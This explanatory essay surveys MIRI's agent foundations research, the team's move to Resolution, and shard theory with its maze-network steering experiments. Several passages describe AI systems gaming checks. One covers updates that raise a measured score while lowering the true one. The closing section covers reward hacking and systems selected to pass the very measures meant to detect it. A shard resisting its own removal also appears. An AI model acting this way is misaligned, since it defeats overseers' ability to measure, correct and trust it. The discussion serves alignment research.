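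Soares had expected MIRI to suffer the full loss of feedback, but he doubted that outsiders gained much from its papers. He wrote that readers often deeply misunderstood the motivation behind them, and that most people in the field found MIRI's excitement about results such as logical induction odd. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky defended confidentiality more broadly. He argued that each publication shortens the time left before AGI, and that researchers who keep publishing until a system is obviously approaching AGI will already have given away almost everything needed to build it.

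Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for ideas that work. After a year without impressive results, Kwa was less worried about sharing his team's work. His reasoning did not clearly apply to MIRI's programme, even though its leaders had largely given up on it, because Soares had not ruled out that the theory was sound, and MIRI had feared that others might misuse a sound theory. MIRI could not be sure the details were harmless without knowing why the programme had failed, and nobody else could work that out while MIRI withheld the details.

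MIRI does not appear to have published a technical account of the programme since. A commenter on MIRI (2025) asked for at least the type of each withheld project and the hours spent on it. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that MIRI published no exhaustive lists because it wanted to be free to try unusual things without justifying each one, not because it feared hastening advanced AI. Asked about failures that had been reasonable bets, he mentioned a "research push of 2020/2021", a many-person project on a speculative idea that had produced essentially nothing. He was speaking for himself and did not say whether he meant the programme begun in 2017, an attempt to rescue it, or something else.

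## MIRI's turn to governance and what became of agent foundations

While its confidential programme was running, MIRI also kept a team working on agent foundations, which it had made its main research area in 2013. The team outlasted the programme by a few years. During 2023 MIRI's leaders decided to prioritise policy and public communication, and the team left in June 2024. In 2026 some of its members resumed the work together at another nonprofit, Resolution.

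MIRI's change of strategy could at most count against the claim that the theorems of agent foundations would help with alignment, because it has no bearing on whether those theorems are true.

### Tiling: when an agent can trust its successor

Suppose an AI system can rewrite its own code or build another system to take over its work. Its designers want every later system to keep the safe properties of the first. MIRI's researchers called this the tiling problem, after tiles that repeat across a floor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set it out in 2013 for a simple kind of agent that acts only on what it can prove.

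Such an agent reasons in a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. It takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. Now it considers building a successor that follows the same rule, also using T.

1. The agent must prove that every action the successor takes will be safe.
2. It knows that the successor will act only after proving in T that the action is safe.
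3. To get from "the successor has proved this action safe" to "this action is safe", the agent needs to know that whatever T proves is true.
4. T cannot prove that about itself, so the agent cannot justify building the successor.

The agent could check any given proof after seeing it. But as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains, the agent has to affirm in advance that every judgement its successor might make is correct, and it cannot do this even for its own reasoning.

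The fourth step rests on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. If T can prove the sentence "if T proves X, then X is true", then T can already prove X. The reason comes from Kurt Gödel's discovery that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X is true".
2. Add to T the assumption that X is false. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove X.
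3. T fails to prove X exactly when the enlarged system contains no contradiction. So the enlarged system has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent.
5. Since "X is false" contradicts T, T proves X.

Now let X be "0 = 1". If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove that 0 = 1, and from that it could prove anything, including that every action is safe.

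One way round the problem is to give each successor a weaker system than its predecessor's. Let T1 be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, let T2 add the same assumption about T1, and T3 the same about T2. An agent that uses T3 can approve a successor that uses T2, which can approve one that uses T1, which can approve one that uses T. The last agent can't approve another that reasons as well as it does, so the line ends after three replacements.

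Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid the decline in reasoning power. Each constructs an infinite line of agents that can justify activating their successors and whose reasoning power never falls below a fixed level. But agents can also trust their successors too much. Suppose a line of agents must press a button once, at any time. If each agent can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, each leaves the job to the next and none ever presses it. MIRI's researchers called this the procrastination paradox.

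Other researchers have found similar difficulties outside this setting. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agency in game theory and philosophy, become inconsistent once agents can form certain sentences about their own beliefs. It proposes two replacement logics that avoid the problem.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raised an early objection to studying agents of this kind at all. It argued that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, and that a proof about the outside world depends on assumptions about which environments are likely. If those assumptions are arbitrary, the proof is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build an agent like the one above, but the question of trust remains, because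 a learning system that modifies itself also has to rely on a version of itself whose decisions it cannot predict in detail.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) studied a related question about present-day AI agents that propose changes to their own code or prompts. An automated check, such as a set of tests, accepts or rejects each change. They proved that no check that always finishes can accept every improvement and nothing else. Their counterexample is a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check approves it and well if the check rejects it, so either verdict is wrong.

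Guarantees become possible again if the check only has to measure performance within a fixed limit on computation. But Moser and colleagues also constructed a chain of updates in which every step raises the measured score but lowers the true one. The theorem relies on classical mathematical tools and a contrived program, so it rules out a perfect check but not useful ones. It suggests that the trust problem also applies to current systems, but not that MIRI's methods will solve it.

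Demski has moved the research in that direction. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he described tiling as his main programme, intended to find out when AI systems will want to preserve their safety properties and when people can justifiably trust AI systems. His 2024 tiling paper treated self-modification as a special class of actions whose effects the agent knows for certain. According to his *Understanding Trust Project Update*, any action might disrupt the agent's own computation in a 2025 paper, which he considers an incremental improvement.

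### Logical induction and other results

*Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Scott Garrabrant's overview of the field, concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it can't work out all the consequences of its beliefs. Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent can, so it gives no guidance on how likely a distant digit of pi is to be 7, since the answer already follows from the definition of pi.

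Garrabrant and four colleagues addressed this in 2016 with logical induction, a method that treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. A logical inductor sets its prices so that no efficient betting strategy with a limited amount to lose can win an unlimited amount. The group proved that such an algorithm exists and that many other desirable properties follow from this one. The algorithm gives the digit claim a probability of about 10 per cent unless some efficient method can do better. If it is given the information that it will later assign a statement a very high probability, it already assigns that statement a high probability now.

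That is a form of the self-trust that proof-based agents lacked. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and it produces beliefs without providing a way to decide how to act on them. In 2017, Garrabrant described two major obstacles to basing a decision theory on it. Demski now uses logical inductors to model the trust question. According to *Abram Demski*, his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents AI progress. He asks when one should trust the other.

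The table lists other well-known results from the same tradition.

| Result | What it settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracles (2015) | Idealised agents can predict one another without an infinite regress if they can consult a source that answers at random whenever a definite answer would contradict itself | No computer program can play the part of that source exactly |
| Corrigibility (2015) | Conditions that an agent should meet if it is to accept being shut down, and a demonstration that one natural design meets only some of them | A design that meets them all |
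| Functional decision theory (2017) | A single rule for choosing well in several puzzles where someone has predicted the choice | How to define mathematically what would happen if the same reasoning produced a different choice |
| Risks from learned optimization (2019) | A vocabulary for the possibility that a trained system pursues a goal of its own, different from the one it was trained on | How often this happens in practice |

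Experiments cannot refute these theorems and definitions, but they could count against the framework's practical claim, for instance if developers reliably aligned very capable systems without any such theory. Nobody has done that, and agent foundations research has not yet produced a method for aligning a large language model.

### Why MIRI changed its strategy

According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the organisation had become more pessimistic that people would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. Malo Bourgon, who had succeeded Soares as chief executive, had explained the reasons in detail in a strategy update a few months earlier. MIRI would try to bring about an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people, and would explain the danger to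 a broad audience. It would still do research, but probably as a lower priority.

Some of Bourgon's reasons concerned timing. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some people at MIRI more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could reach dangerous AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. In the autumn of 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was nine years, less than the roughly ten years MIRI had already spent on agent foundations. The mean was 14.6 years, and one person answered 52.

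Other reasons were political. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in machine learning, publicly warned of the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a catastrophe was. These events bear on whether governments might act, regardless of whether any claim in agent foundations is true.

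Very little in the update bears on those claims. Bourgon wrote that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress relative to what was needed, which is some evidence that the problems are hard. He did not say that a theory of agents was the wrong goal. The update gave the gap in technical understanding as the main reason the situation was dire, so MIRI still believed that people needed roughly this kind of knowledge.

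Soares and Yudkowsky went further. They thought that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, but should first enhance human cognition and leave alignment to their more capable successors. On that view, extra time alone would not be enough, but the problem would still need solving.

Practitioners of agent foundations mean it for systems capable enough to modify themselves and outwit their designers. GPT-4 was not such a system, so a theory of ideal agents might describe it poorly without this being a serious objection to the framework. Bourgon did not consider this possible objection, which arises because developers built GPT-4 by training a network on human writing, without such a theory.

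Not all of MIRI's staff accepted the new priorities. In a footnote to the update, one agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pressing for regulation, but thought that research was its greater advantage over the medium and long term. They wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and to use its experience of agent foundations to develop theory that could support safety standards. They expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years. The disagreement was about where MIRI could do the most good, and neither side relied on a finding about agent foundations.

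MIRI's leaders were at least partly right that people would listen. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that by September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, the chance of extinction had become an urgent question for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people. It is less clear whether governments will agree to a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) drafted terms for one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but acknowledged that the political will for it did not yet exist.

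### The team's departure

The update had promised continued investment in research, but a few months later MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and that its members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic as AI advanced that this type of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI praised the team's work and did not say that any of it was wrong.

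MIRI's senior leaders had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, with its own restricted funding. They decided against both, and the announcement did not explain why.

A reader of the newsletter argued that a halt is useful because it gives people time to solve the problem, and asked why an organisation that campaigns for one would not at least host the research. A member of MIRI's staff replied that the leaders did not have "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, though the employee considered its existence a net benefit. MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research and expected to sponsor more. The stated reason was lack of time, but that cannot have been the whole reason, because the leaders ranked agent foundations below other research that faced the same deadline.

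Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that agent foundations should be ready for a period when AI systems could help with research. After talking to the team, the commenter concluded that its members would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work and let them raise their own money. No such organisation existed yet. The new Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and received relatively little funding.

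Demski spent much of the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the closure, and was then out of work for more than a month. He opened a page for monthly donations, though he did not expect it to become his main income. He later received grants and donations for his research in 2025 and 2026, and began raising money for 2027.

### What MIRI does now

MIRI describes its technical work mostly in the past tense. On its website, it states that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency" and that its priority is to inform the world about the situation. It wants all AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that anyone who builds superintelligence with methods like today's will cause human extinction. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller.

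In June 2026 MIRI was also publishing daily news and commentary on AI, according to its *Announcing* (2026). Its technical governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Scher, a member of the team, reported that it works out how countries could halt AI development and verify that others had done so, and that it ran a fellowship over the summer to find new researchers. By the end of 2025 MIRI was doing only a little technical alignment research of its own.

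The new strategy has attracted donors. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the organisation raised about $3.4 million in its first fundraiser in six years, then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Its reserves roughly tripled.

### Agent foundations at Resolution

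The framework has moved to Resolution, a large nonprofit that began in 2026 under the name Sequent. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, founded it. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the research. Resolution aims to have between 40 and 80 staff within two years.

Its founders think AI companies mostly find problems by experiment and then fix them, which gives no principled reason to expect good behaviour in untested situations. They want such reasons before anyone trains a superintelligence. These could come from a better scientific understanding of how networks learn, or from proofs that a training method makes unsafe behaviour as rare as desired, given enough training and data and certain assumptions about the process. The founders do not expect to prove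 this for neural networks themselves.

The founders do not know of any approach likely to succeed alone, so they plan to pursue several and use AI heavily to speed them up. Agent foundations was among the candidates from the start, listed under game theory. The founders hope that ideas from such long-term agendas can also improve the training of existing language models.

Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The guaranteed part is more than fourteen times MIRI's peak annual spending, though it has to pay for every line of research and a great deal of computing.

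In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen named the members as himself, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. They intend to continue in the spirit of MIRI's team and to hire more researchers. Their first projects concern how minds form concepts, when trust is legitimate, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen lists tiling agents and logical induction among the earlier results to build on.

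Gillen wrote that the new team's work, like most AI safety research in his opinion, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying or stopping the race is generally a higher priority. He did not present the team as a reply to MIRI's pessimism, but he still saw value in continuing "to chip away at the knowledge needed for alignment".

### Why the work could resume

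MIRI's leaders and Gillen agree about how little time is left, yet MIRI stopped paying for agent foundations research and Gillen joined a team to do it. Their shared forecast can't explain the difference. The founders of Resolution also think superintelligence might arrive in the next few years, so time is at least as short as it was in 2024. The researchers had found an employer that wanted theory and had the money for it. MIRI had compared agent foundations with a campaign for a global halt, whereas Resolution compared it with other theoretical research, and a project can easily seem less useful than such a campaign but still rank well among theoretical projects.

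The return also fits with the absence of any refutation. If MIRI had found a central claim to be false, the new team would have had to answer the finding or change the claim, and Gillen's announcement contains neither an answer nor a change. But the return is weak evidence that the claims are true. Demski never stopped believing in the research and published on tiling in both 2024 and 2025, so the main change in 2026 was that the work regained institutional support. The founders' interest is slightly stronger evidence because they came from other approaches, although they expect that any of their bets could fail.

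Unlike MIRI's team in 2024, the new team can respond to the shortage of time by using AI systems, which have begun to prove significant new mathematics. Gillen gave this as one reason for joining, though he did not know how much the systems would help. If a theory needs fifteen more years of human work and superintelligence is three years away, the researchers need to work five times as fast. But if a third of that work is deciding what to define and which theorems are worth proving, and AI cannot speed up this part, the theory would take at least five years even if AI did the rest instantly.

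That division matters for agent foundations, where much of the difficulty is finding the right concepts. The founders of Resolution suggest choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they think current AI models have less of the judgement this requires than the best human researchers.

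## What shard theory claimed and how far it was tested

Shard theory starts from the training process and tries to explain what goals it produces, whereas agent foundations starts from ideal agents and studies what they would do. In *Shard Theory*, David Udell described it as a research programme on how the rewards a system receives relate to the values it learns. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher in Berkeley, published the main statement of the theory in September 2022. Their account concerned human values, but they expected AI systems to form values in a similar way, because developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to the reward.

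### How a shard forms

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to like juice.

1. Reward event: the hungry baby happens to sip from a juice pouch. Circuits that the genome specifies detect the sugar and send out a reward.
2. Credit assignment: the brain strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as the one that moved the baby's hand towards the pouch.
3. Context-dependent influence: the baby now tends to grab a pouch when it sees one within reach. At other times the tendency has no effect.
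4. Connection to a model of the world: the baby has also been learning to predict its surroundings. One day it knows there is juice behind it, happens to turn round, and grabs the pouch. The reward strengthens turning round too, in situations where the baby believes there is juice behind it.
5. Bidding over plans: by now, other rewards have created other influences, for instance towards friendly adults. When the baby starts to plan, each active influence makes some plans more likely and others less so.

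A shard is the set of influences that grew out of similar rewards in the past. Most shards are simple, and Pope and Turner thought these shards pursued goals only in the sense that a thermostat does.

The theory does not specify what form the bids take or how the brain combines them, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the juice shard adds 3 points to any plan that ends in juice, and the shard for adults adds 2 to any plan that ends with an aunt. If the baby has to choose between the two, it will fetch the juice, but going to an aunt who is holding a juice pouch scores 5, so the baby will prefer that to either one alone. If nothing brings juice to mind, the juice shard adds no points and the baby goes to the aunt.

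The juice shard steers a person toward juice rather than reward itself, because the computations that the brain strengthened in the second step were about a juice pouch, not the circuit that detects sugar. Pope and Turner used this to explain why most people do not want a wire in the brain that stimulates their reward circuits. A person who likes juice can predict that she would drink less of it after getting the wire, so her juice shard steers her away from getting it.

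Shard theory assumes that the brain constantly learns to predict its inputs, that it also learns from reward, and that the local wiring of the cortex is mostly random at birth. From the last assumption, Pope and Turner inferred that the genome cannot directly make people afraid of death, because it does not determine where in the brain the concept of death will form.

They also used the theory to explain familiar quirks of behaviour. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same amount to save a child far away. According to the theory, this is because most of the rewards that taught them to help children came face to face. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile strengthens the thoughts that led to it and so creates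 a friendship shard that is active when the friend is nearby.

These explanations were given after the facts were known, so they are weak evidence. But the theory does rule out some claims. Pope and Turner made up one, that people become timid near tall sunflowers, and said shard theory implies it is false, because no plausible history of rewards would have produced such a shard.

### The opposing picture

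Shard theory opposed the idea that a capable trained system is best understood as maximising one quantity, such as its training reward or a utility function, which scores every possible outcome. Turner had argued earlier in 2022 that reward is more like a chisel that shapes a network than a goal the network pursues.

The disagreement matters for safety. If a system maximises a single goal, developers have to get that goal almost exactly right, because the best outcome by a slightly wrong measure may contain nothing that people value. A system with many partial values might keep some concern for people even if its training was imperfect.

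On the podcast AXRP, Pope said that GPT-4's goal is not to minimise its prediction errors, although OpenAI trained it to do so. He doubted that any method exists for giving an AI system an arbitrary goal, and wanted developers to imitate the process that gives people their values. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph records the colours more accurately than a second painter could, but the painter may also reproduce the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint, even if nobody thought to measure them. Pope worried most about features of human values that researchers do not know they need to copy.

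### Nine theses

In December 2022 the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan divided the theory into nine theses. He was not a member of Turner and Pope's group, Team Shard, and warned that he might misrepresent its views in places. One thesis concerns goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in situations that differ from its training.

| Thesis | Could researchers test it? | What would count against it |
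|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents consist of shards | Partly, but nobody has defined a shard precisely | A system pursues the same goal in every context |
| 2. Shards mostly care about things in the agent's model of the world, and seldom about sensations or reward | Yes | Given the choice, a system takes the sensation or reward without the thing |
| 3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement learning has shaped | Not until someone specifies the bids and the planner | Nothing definite yet |
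| 4. The reward function is a poor description of what a trained system pursues | Yes | A system adopts any new way of getting reward as soon as it understands it |
| 5. Shards that pursue their goals strategically in all contexts will take control | Yes, by following a system through training | Narrow, habit-like shards keep their influence as the system becomes more capable |
| 6. Values depend heavily on the order of experiences and little on the network's design | Yes | The order makes little difference, or the design makes a large one |
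| 7. Developers can reliably shape a system's final values by varying its rewards | Yes | The same rewards produce different values in repeated runs |
| 8. Goal misgeneralization is not a problem for alignment | Not directly, because it is a view about how to divide up the problem | A failure of thesis 7 would remove its support |
| 9. The theory is a good model of how human values form | Yes | People inherit specific values that their history of rewards cannot explain |

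The eighth thesis is less complacent than it sounds. Researchers often divide alignment into choosing the right objective and getting the system to adopt it. Shard theorists expected every system to learn values that differed from its reward function, and they hoped to choose rewards that would make those values good.

Chan had some evidence against the sixth and seventh theses. Small networks can learn clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, by combining waves of certain frequencies. The number of frequencies varied greatly with the network's design. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, used three to five main frequencies, while a simpler kind of network with a similar number of parameters used up to 50. Transformers trained on the same data from different random starting settings also used different frequencies. But these frequencies are part of a method of calculation,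 and values might depend less on such details.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller challenged the ninth thesis by pointing out that many human values are highly heritable. Turner answered such objections by noting that mathematical ability is heritable too, though he thought it unlikely that the genome contains ready-made mathematical skills. Genes could instead affect how fast certain brain regions learn or how they are initially connected. This explanation makes heritability compatible with the theory but the ninth thesis harder to test, since almost any inherited difference could have such a cause.

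### The maze experiments

Chan had recommended looking for shards in small networks, including some that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to solve mazes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Turner proposed and supervised the project.

The network takes a picture of a whole maze as input and moves a mouse one square at a time. It has 3.5 million parameters, and Langosco's group had trained it on 100,000 mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, and the network learned to reach it almost every time. Mini and colleagues then tested it in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

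To find out whether this was random, they sampled 10,000 mazes and kept those in which the mouse had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. They also excluded mazes with cheese in the usual top-right block, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these, so anyone who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time, which removes more than a third of the errors. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese under these conditions:

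- the cheese was close to the top-right corner in a straight line;
- the path from the fork to the cheese was short;
- the cheese was close to the fork in a straight line, even through walls.

The effect of straight-line distance matters most for the theory. If a simple maximiser gives more weight to early rewards than late ones, its behaviour should depend on how many steps away the cheese is, not on the straight-line distance through walls. Turner had proposed testing for this effect before the project began, because he expected cheese that looks close to activate a cheese shard more strongly.

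The evidence for it is weak, however. Leaving this distance out of the statistical model reduced its accuracy only from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent, whereas leaving out the distance between the cheese and the corner reduced it to 75.9 per cent. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork made no difference. Mini and colleagues also examined 13 networks, including the main one, that had been trained with cheese in top-right blocks of different sizes. The other two distances had the expected effect in all 13, but the straight-line distance had it in only nine.

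### Channels that tracked the cheese

Mini and colleagues next examined the network's activations about halfway through, which form 128 grids, called channels, each with 16 rows and 16 columns. By eye, they found 11 channels whose high values moved with the cheese.

They tested this by replacing the activations in those 11 channels with values from another maze. If the channels encode only the cheese's location, values from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, values from mazes with cheese in the same place changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for values from mazes with cheese elsewhere.

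A broader measure gave a less impressive result. The researchers averaged the change in the network's action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes, then repeated the test with 11 other randomly chosen channels.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

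The cheese's location mattered only for the tracking channels, as expected. But replacing these channels had a larger effect than replacing the others even when the cheese was in the same place, so they probably carry other information too. Mini and colleagues acknowledged that these figures were somewhat weaker than their hypothesis implied. They suspected that they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour.

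They could also steer the mouse by changing just one of the 32,768 activations at one point in the network. When they set a single activation in one channel to 5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the mouse's usual route to the top right.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct path to a target. On 13-by-13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. At 0.647 per step, the mouse has only about a 1.3 per cent chance of completing a ten-step path without a wrong or wasted move, although it may still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either change, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that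 the researchers had not found.

### Subtracting the cheese vector

Another experiment used the difference that cheese makes to the network's activations:

1. Run the network at the start of a maze with cheese in it, and record the activations halfway through.
2. Remove the cheese and record them again.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. The result is the cheese vector.
4. Let the mouse move through the maze with the cheese back in place, and subtract the vector from the activations at every step.

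Suppose two activations on the starting square are 5 and 2 with cheese and 1 and 2 without it. The cheese vector is then 4 and 0. If the activations on a later square are 6 and 3, the intervention subtracts the vector and changes them to 2 and 3. On the starting square, the subtraction restores the activations for a maze without cheese, but it is not guaranteed to have a sensible effect elsewhere.

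In 100 mazes, the median probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. It usually went towards the top right instead. Random numbers of similar size made its movements incoherent, so the effect did not come from disturbing the network in general.

Mini and colleagues concluded that subtracting the cheese vector mostly stops the network from detecting cheese at a particular place, though in a few mazes the mouse then behaved differently from how it did with no cheese. The vector had at first looked like a measure of how strongly the network was driving the mouse towards cheese, but adding it did not make the mouse seek cheese more often. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

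One reader also asked why the channel researchers used to steer the mouse should count as part of the network's motivation, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Changing the address on a person's shopping list can send her to the wrong shop without changing which groceries she wants. The experiments show that researchers can redirect the mouse, but don't cleanly separate what it wants from what it perceives.

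A vector for the top-right corner had a similar asymmetry. Adding it drew the mouse further into the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Adding this vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, which fits the idea of separate influences. Turner's group later applied the same arithmetic to language models.

### Which theses the mazes tested

The results support the first thesis best. The network's behaviour depended on context in partly predictable ways, and the researchers could weaken its pursuit of cheese without destroying its ability to navigate. But they also described a simpler explanation that they had not ruled out. The network might value being near the corner, give the cheese a fixed value, prefer early rewards, and fail to account for the game ending when it reaches the cheese. They doubted that this model would fit the data, but thought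 it deserved a fair test.

The mazes also support the fourth thesis to some extent, because the mouse passed visible cheese, the only source of reward, to reach an empty corner. But Langosco's group had already shown this behavior, and a system that sought reward but wrongly predicted it would be in the corner would do the same. The channels that represent the cheese slightly support the second thesis. Cheese and reward always occurred together in training, so the experiment could not show which of them the network had learned to seek.

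The study could not test the third thesis, because shards need plans to bid on and Turner thought a network of this design could hardly learn to search through possible plans. Nor did it test the fifth, sixth and ninth theses, since it did not follow the network through training to see whether one shard took control, compare different designs, or examine people. It offered only a hint of support for the seventh. Networks trained with cheese in the top one or four squares never pursued cheese outside the top-right block, whereas those trained with larger areas did. The training conditions therefore affected the result, but nobody had chosen a value in advance and then reliably produced it.

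A reader of the study suggested a test using DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that builds an explicit model of its environment. He was willing to bet at even odds that it would reach the cheese in more than 90 per cent of the new mazes. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by that, and very surprised by more than 99 per cent. Such a result would suggest that the competing influences came from a weak training method and would fade in stronger systems.

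### Soares on the diamond maximiser

MIRI researchers had posed the problem of designing an AI system that makes as much diamond as possible, reasoning that anyone who could aim a system at such a simple goal would have learned something about aiming it at any goal. In 2022, Turner proposed solving it by training the system in situations involving diamonds and choosing the rewards so that it forms a strong diamond shard.

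Nate Soares objected that a system trained only to approach diamonds would never become very intelligent. Developers would need to add tasks that require thinking, and rewarding those tasks would create other shards, such as ones for understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The diamond shard might also be slightly wrong, favouring glittering things or being near diamonds.

Soares's main objection was that there was no reason to expect a system with many shards to settle on making diamonds once it became clever enough to examine its own values and resolve the conflicts between them. Many people, for example, could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but could drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, such a person might decide to care more about distant victims, or less about those nearby.

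Pope and Turner's theory contains part of an answer. A diamond shard would bid against any change that it expects to lead to fewer diamonds, just as the juice shard bids against the wire in the brain. This explains why a shard would resist its own removal, but not why the diamond shard would win when all the other shards would resist theirs too. Soares added that even a partial success would miss the point, which was to learn how to aim a system precisely.

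### Unexplained steps in the alignment scheme

A plan from Team Shard, *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme*, had the following steps:

1. Work out how training produces values.
2. Develop tools for reading a language model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers.
3. Use both to give a powerful language model a chosen value, such as niceness.
4. Leave the rest of the alignment problem to researchers who have that model's help.

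By the plan's own account, the first two steps "contain almost all of the original alignment problem". Its defence was that every successful approach to aligning trained systems will need a theory of how values form. The team had begun to look for such a theory by training language models on text adventures. An early model was too weak for this, and tended to write that it had got the gold out of the locked box instead of finding a way to open the box.

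A critic replied that a model's words do not reveal its real thoughts, so a readable chain of thought would not show its values. The team hoped to limit how much reasoning the model could do without writing it down, and to examine the rest with other tools. The critic also thought the team should start with much simpler systems. The team answered that values in toy systems would probably not resemble those in large ones, and that agents in the game *Minecraft* were so incompetent that nobody could distinguish their values from their mistakes.

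Turner answered a related criticism, that the theory leaves too many choices open, by pointing out that alignment might turn out to be easy. If ordinary training gives systems many values, including some concern for people, alignment could succeed before anyone understands why. But this argument gives developers no way to know beforehand whether ordinary training will be enough.

### How agents emerge from shards

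Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, complained that shard theory was not a theory or even a hypothesis. He thought it restated what many machine-learning researchers already assume, that a network is a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. He thought the interesting question was how simple heuristics combine into agents that pursue consistent long-term goals, as when a person who cares about various people in various situations becomes a strict utilitarian. Ngo thought shard theorists were so keen to reject the single maximiser that they ignored this process.

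Another researcher in the discussion was more sympathetic but found the same gap. The theory describes simple reflexes at the beginning and sophisticated shards that negotiate with each other at the end, but it does not explain how the first become the second, so the original mystery remains on a smaller scale.

Turner replied that a bundle of shallow rules differs from heuristics that build on each other until they amount to intelligence, and that shard theory was about how such heuristics develop. He had written about how agents might emerge, but agreed there was a substantial gap.

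The gap also makes the theory harder to refute. If the fifth thesis is right, one strategic shard may come to control a mature system and make it behave like the single maximiser that the theory opposed. Its supporters could then count both inconsistent and consistent behaviour as confirmation, unless they said when the change should happen.

### Reward hacking and reasoning models

Chan had given a reason to expect the fourth thesis to become less accurate as AI improved. A system that learns one task can do well by pursuing something that accompanies reward, such as cheese. When developers train a system on thousands of tasks, fewer such stand-ins work on all of them, and training increasingly favours systems that aim at reward itself. A commenter objected that developers do not want this and will change the training when they notice it. Chan answered that developers would then be selecting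 systems that do well on whatever measure they use to notice it.

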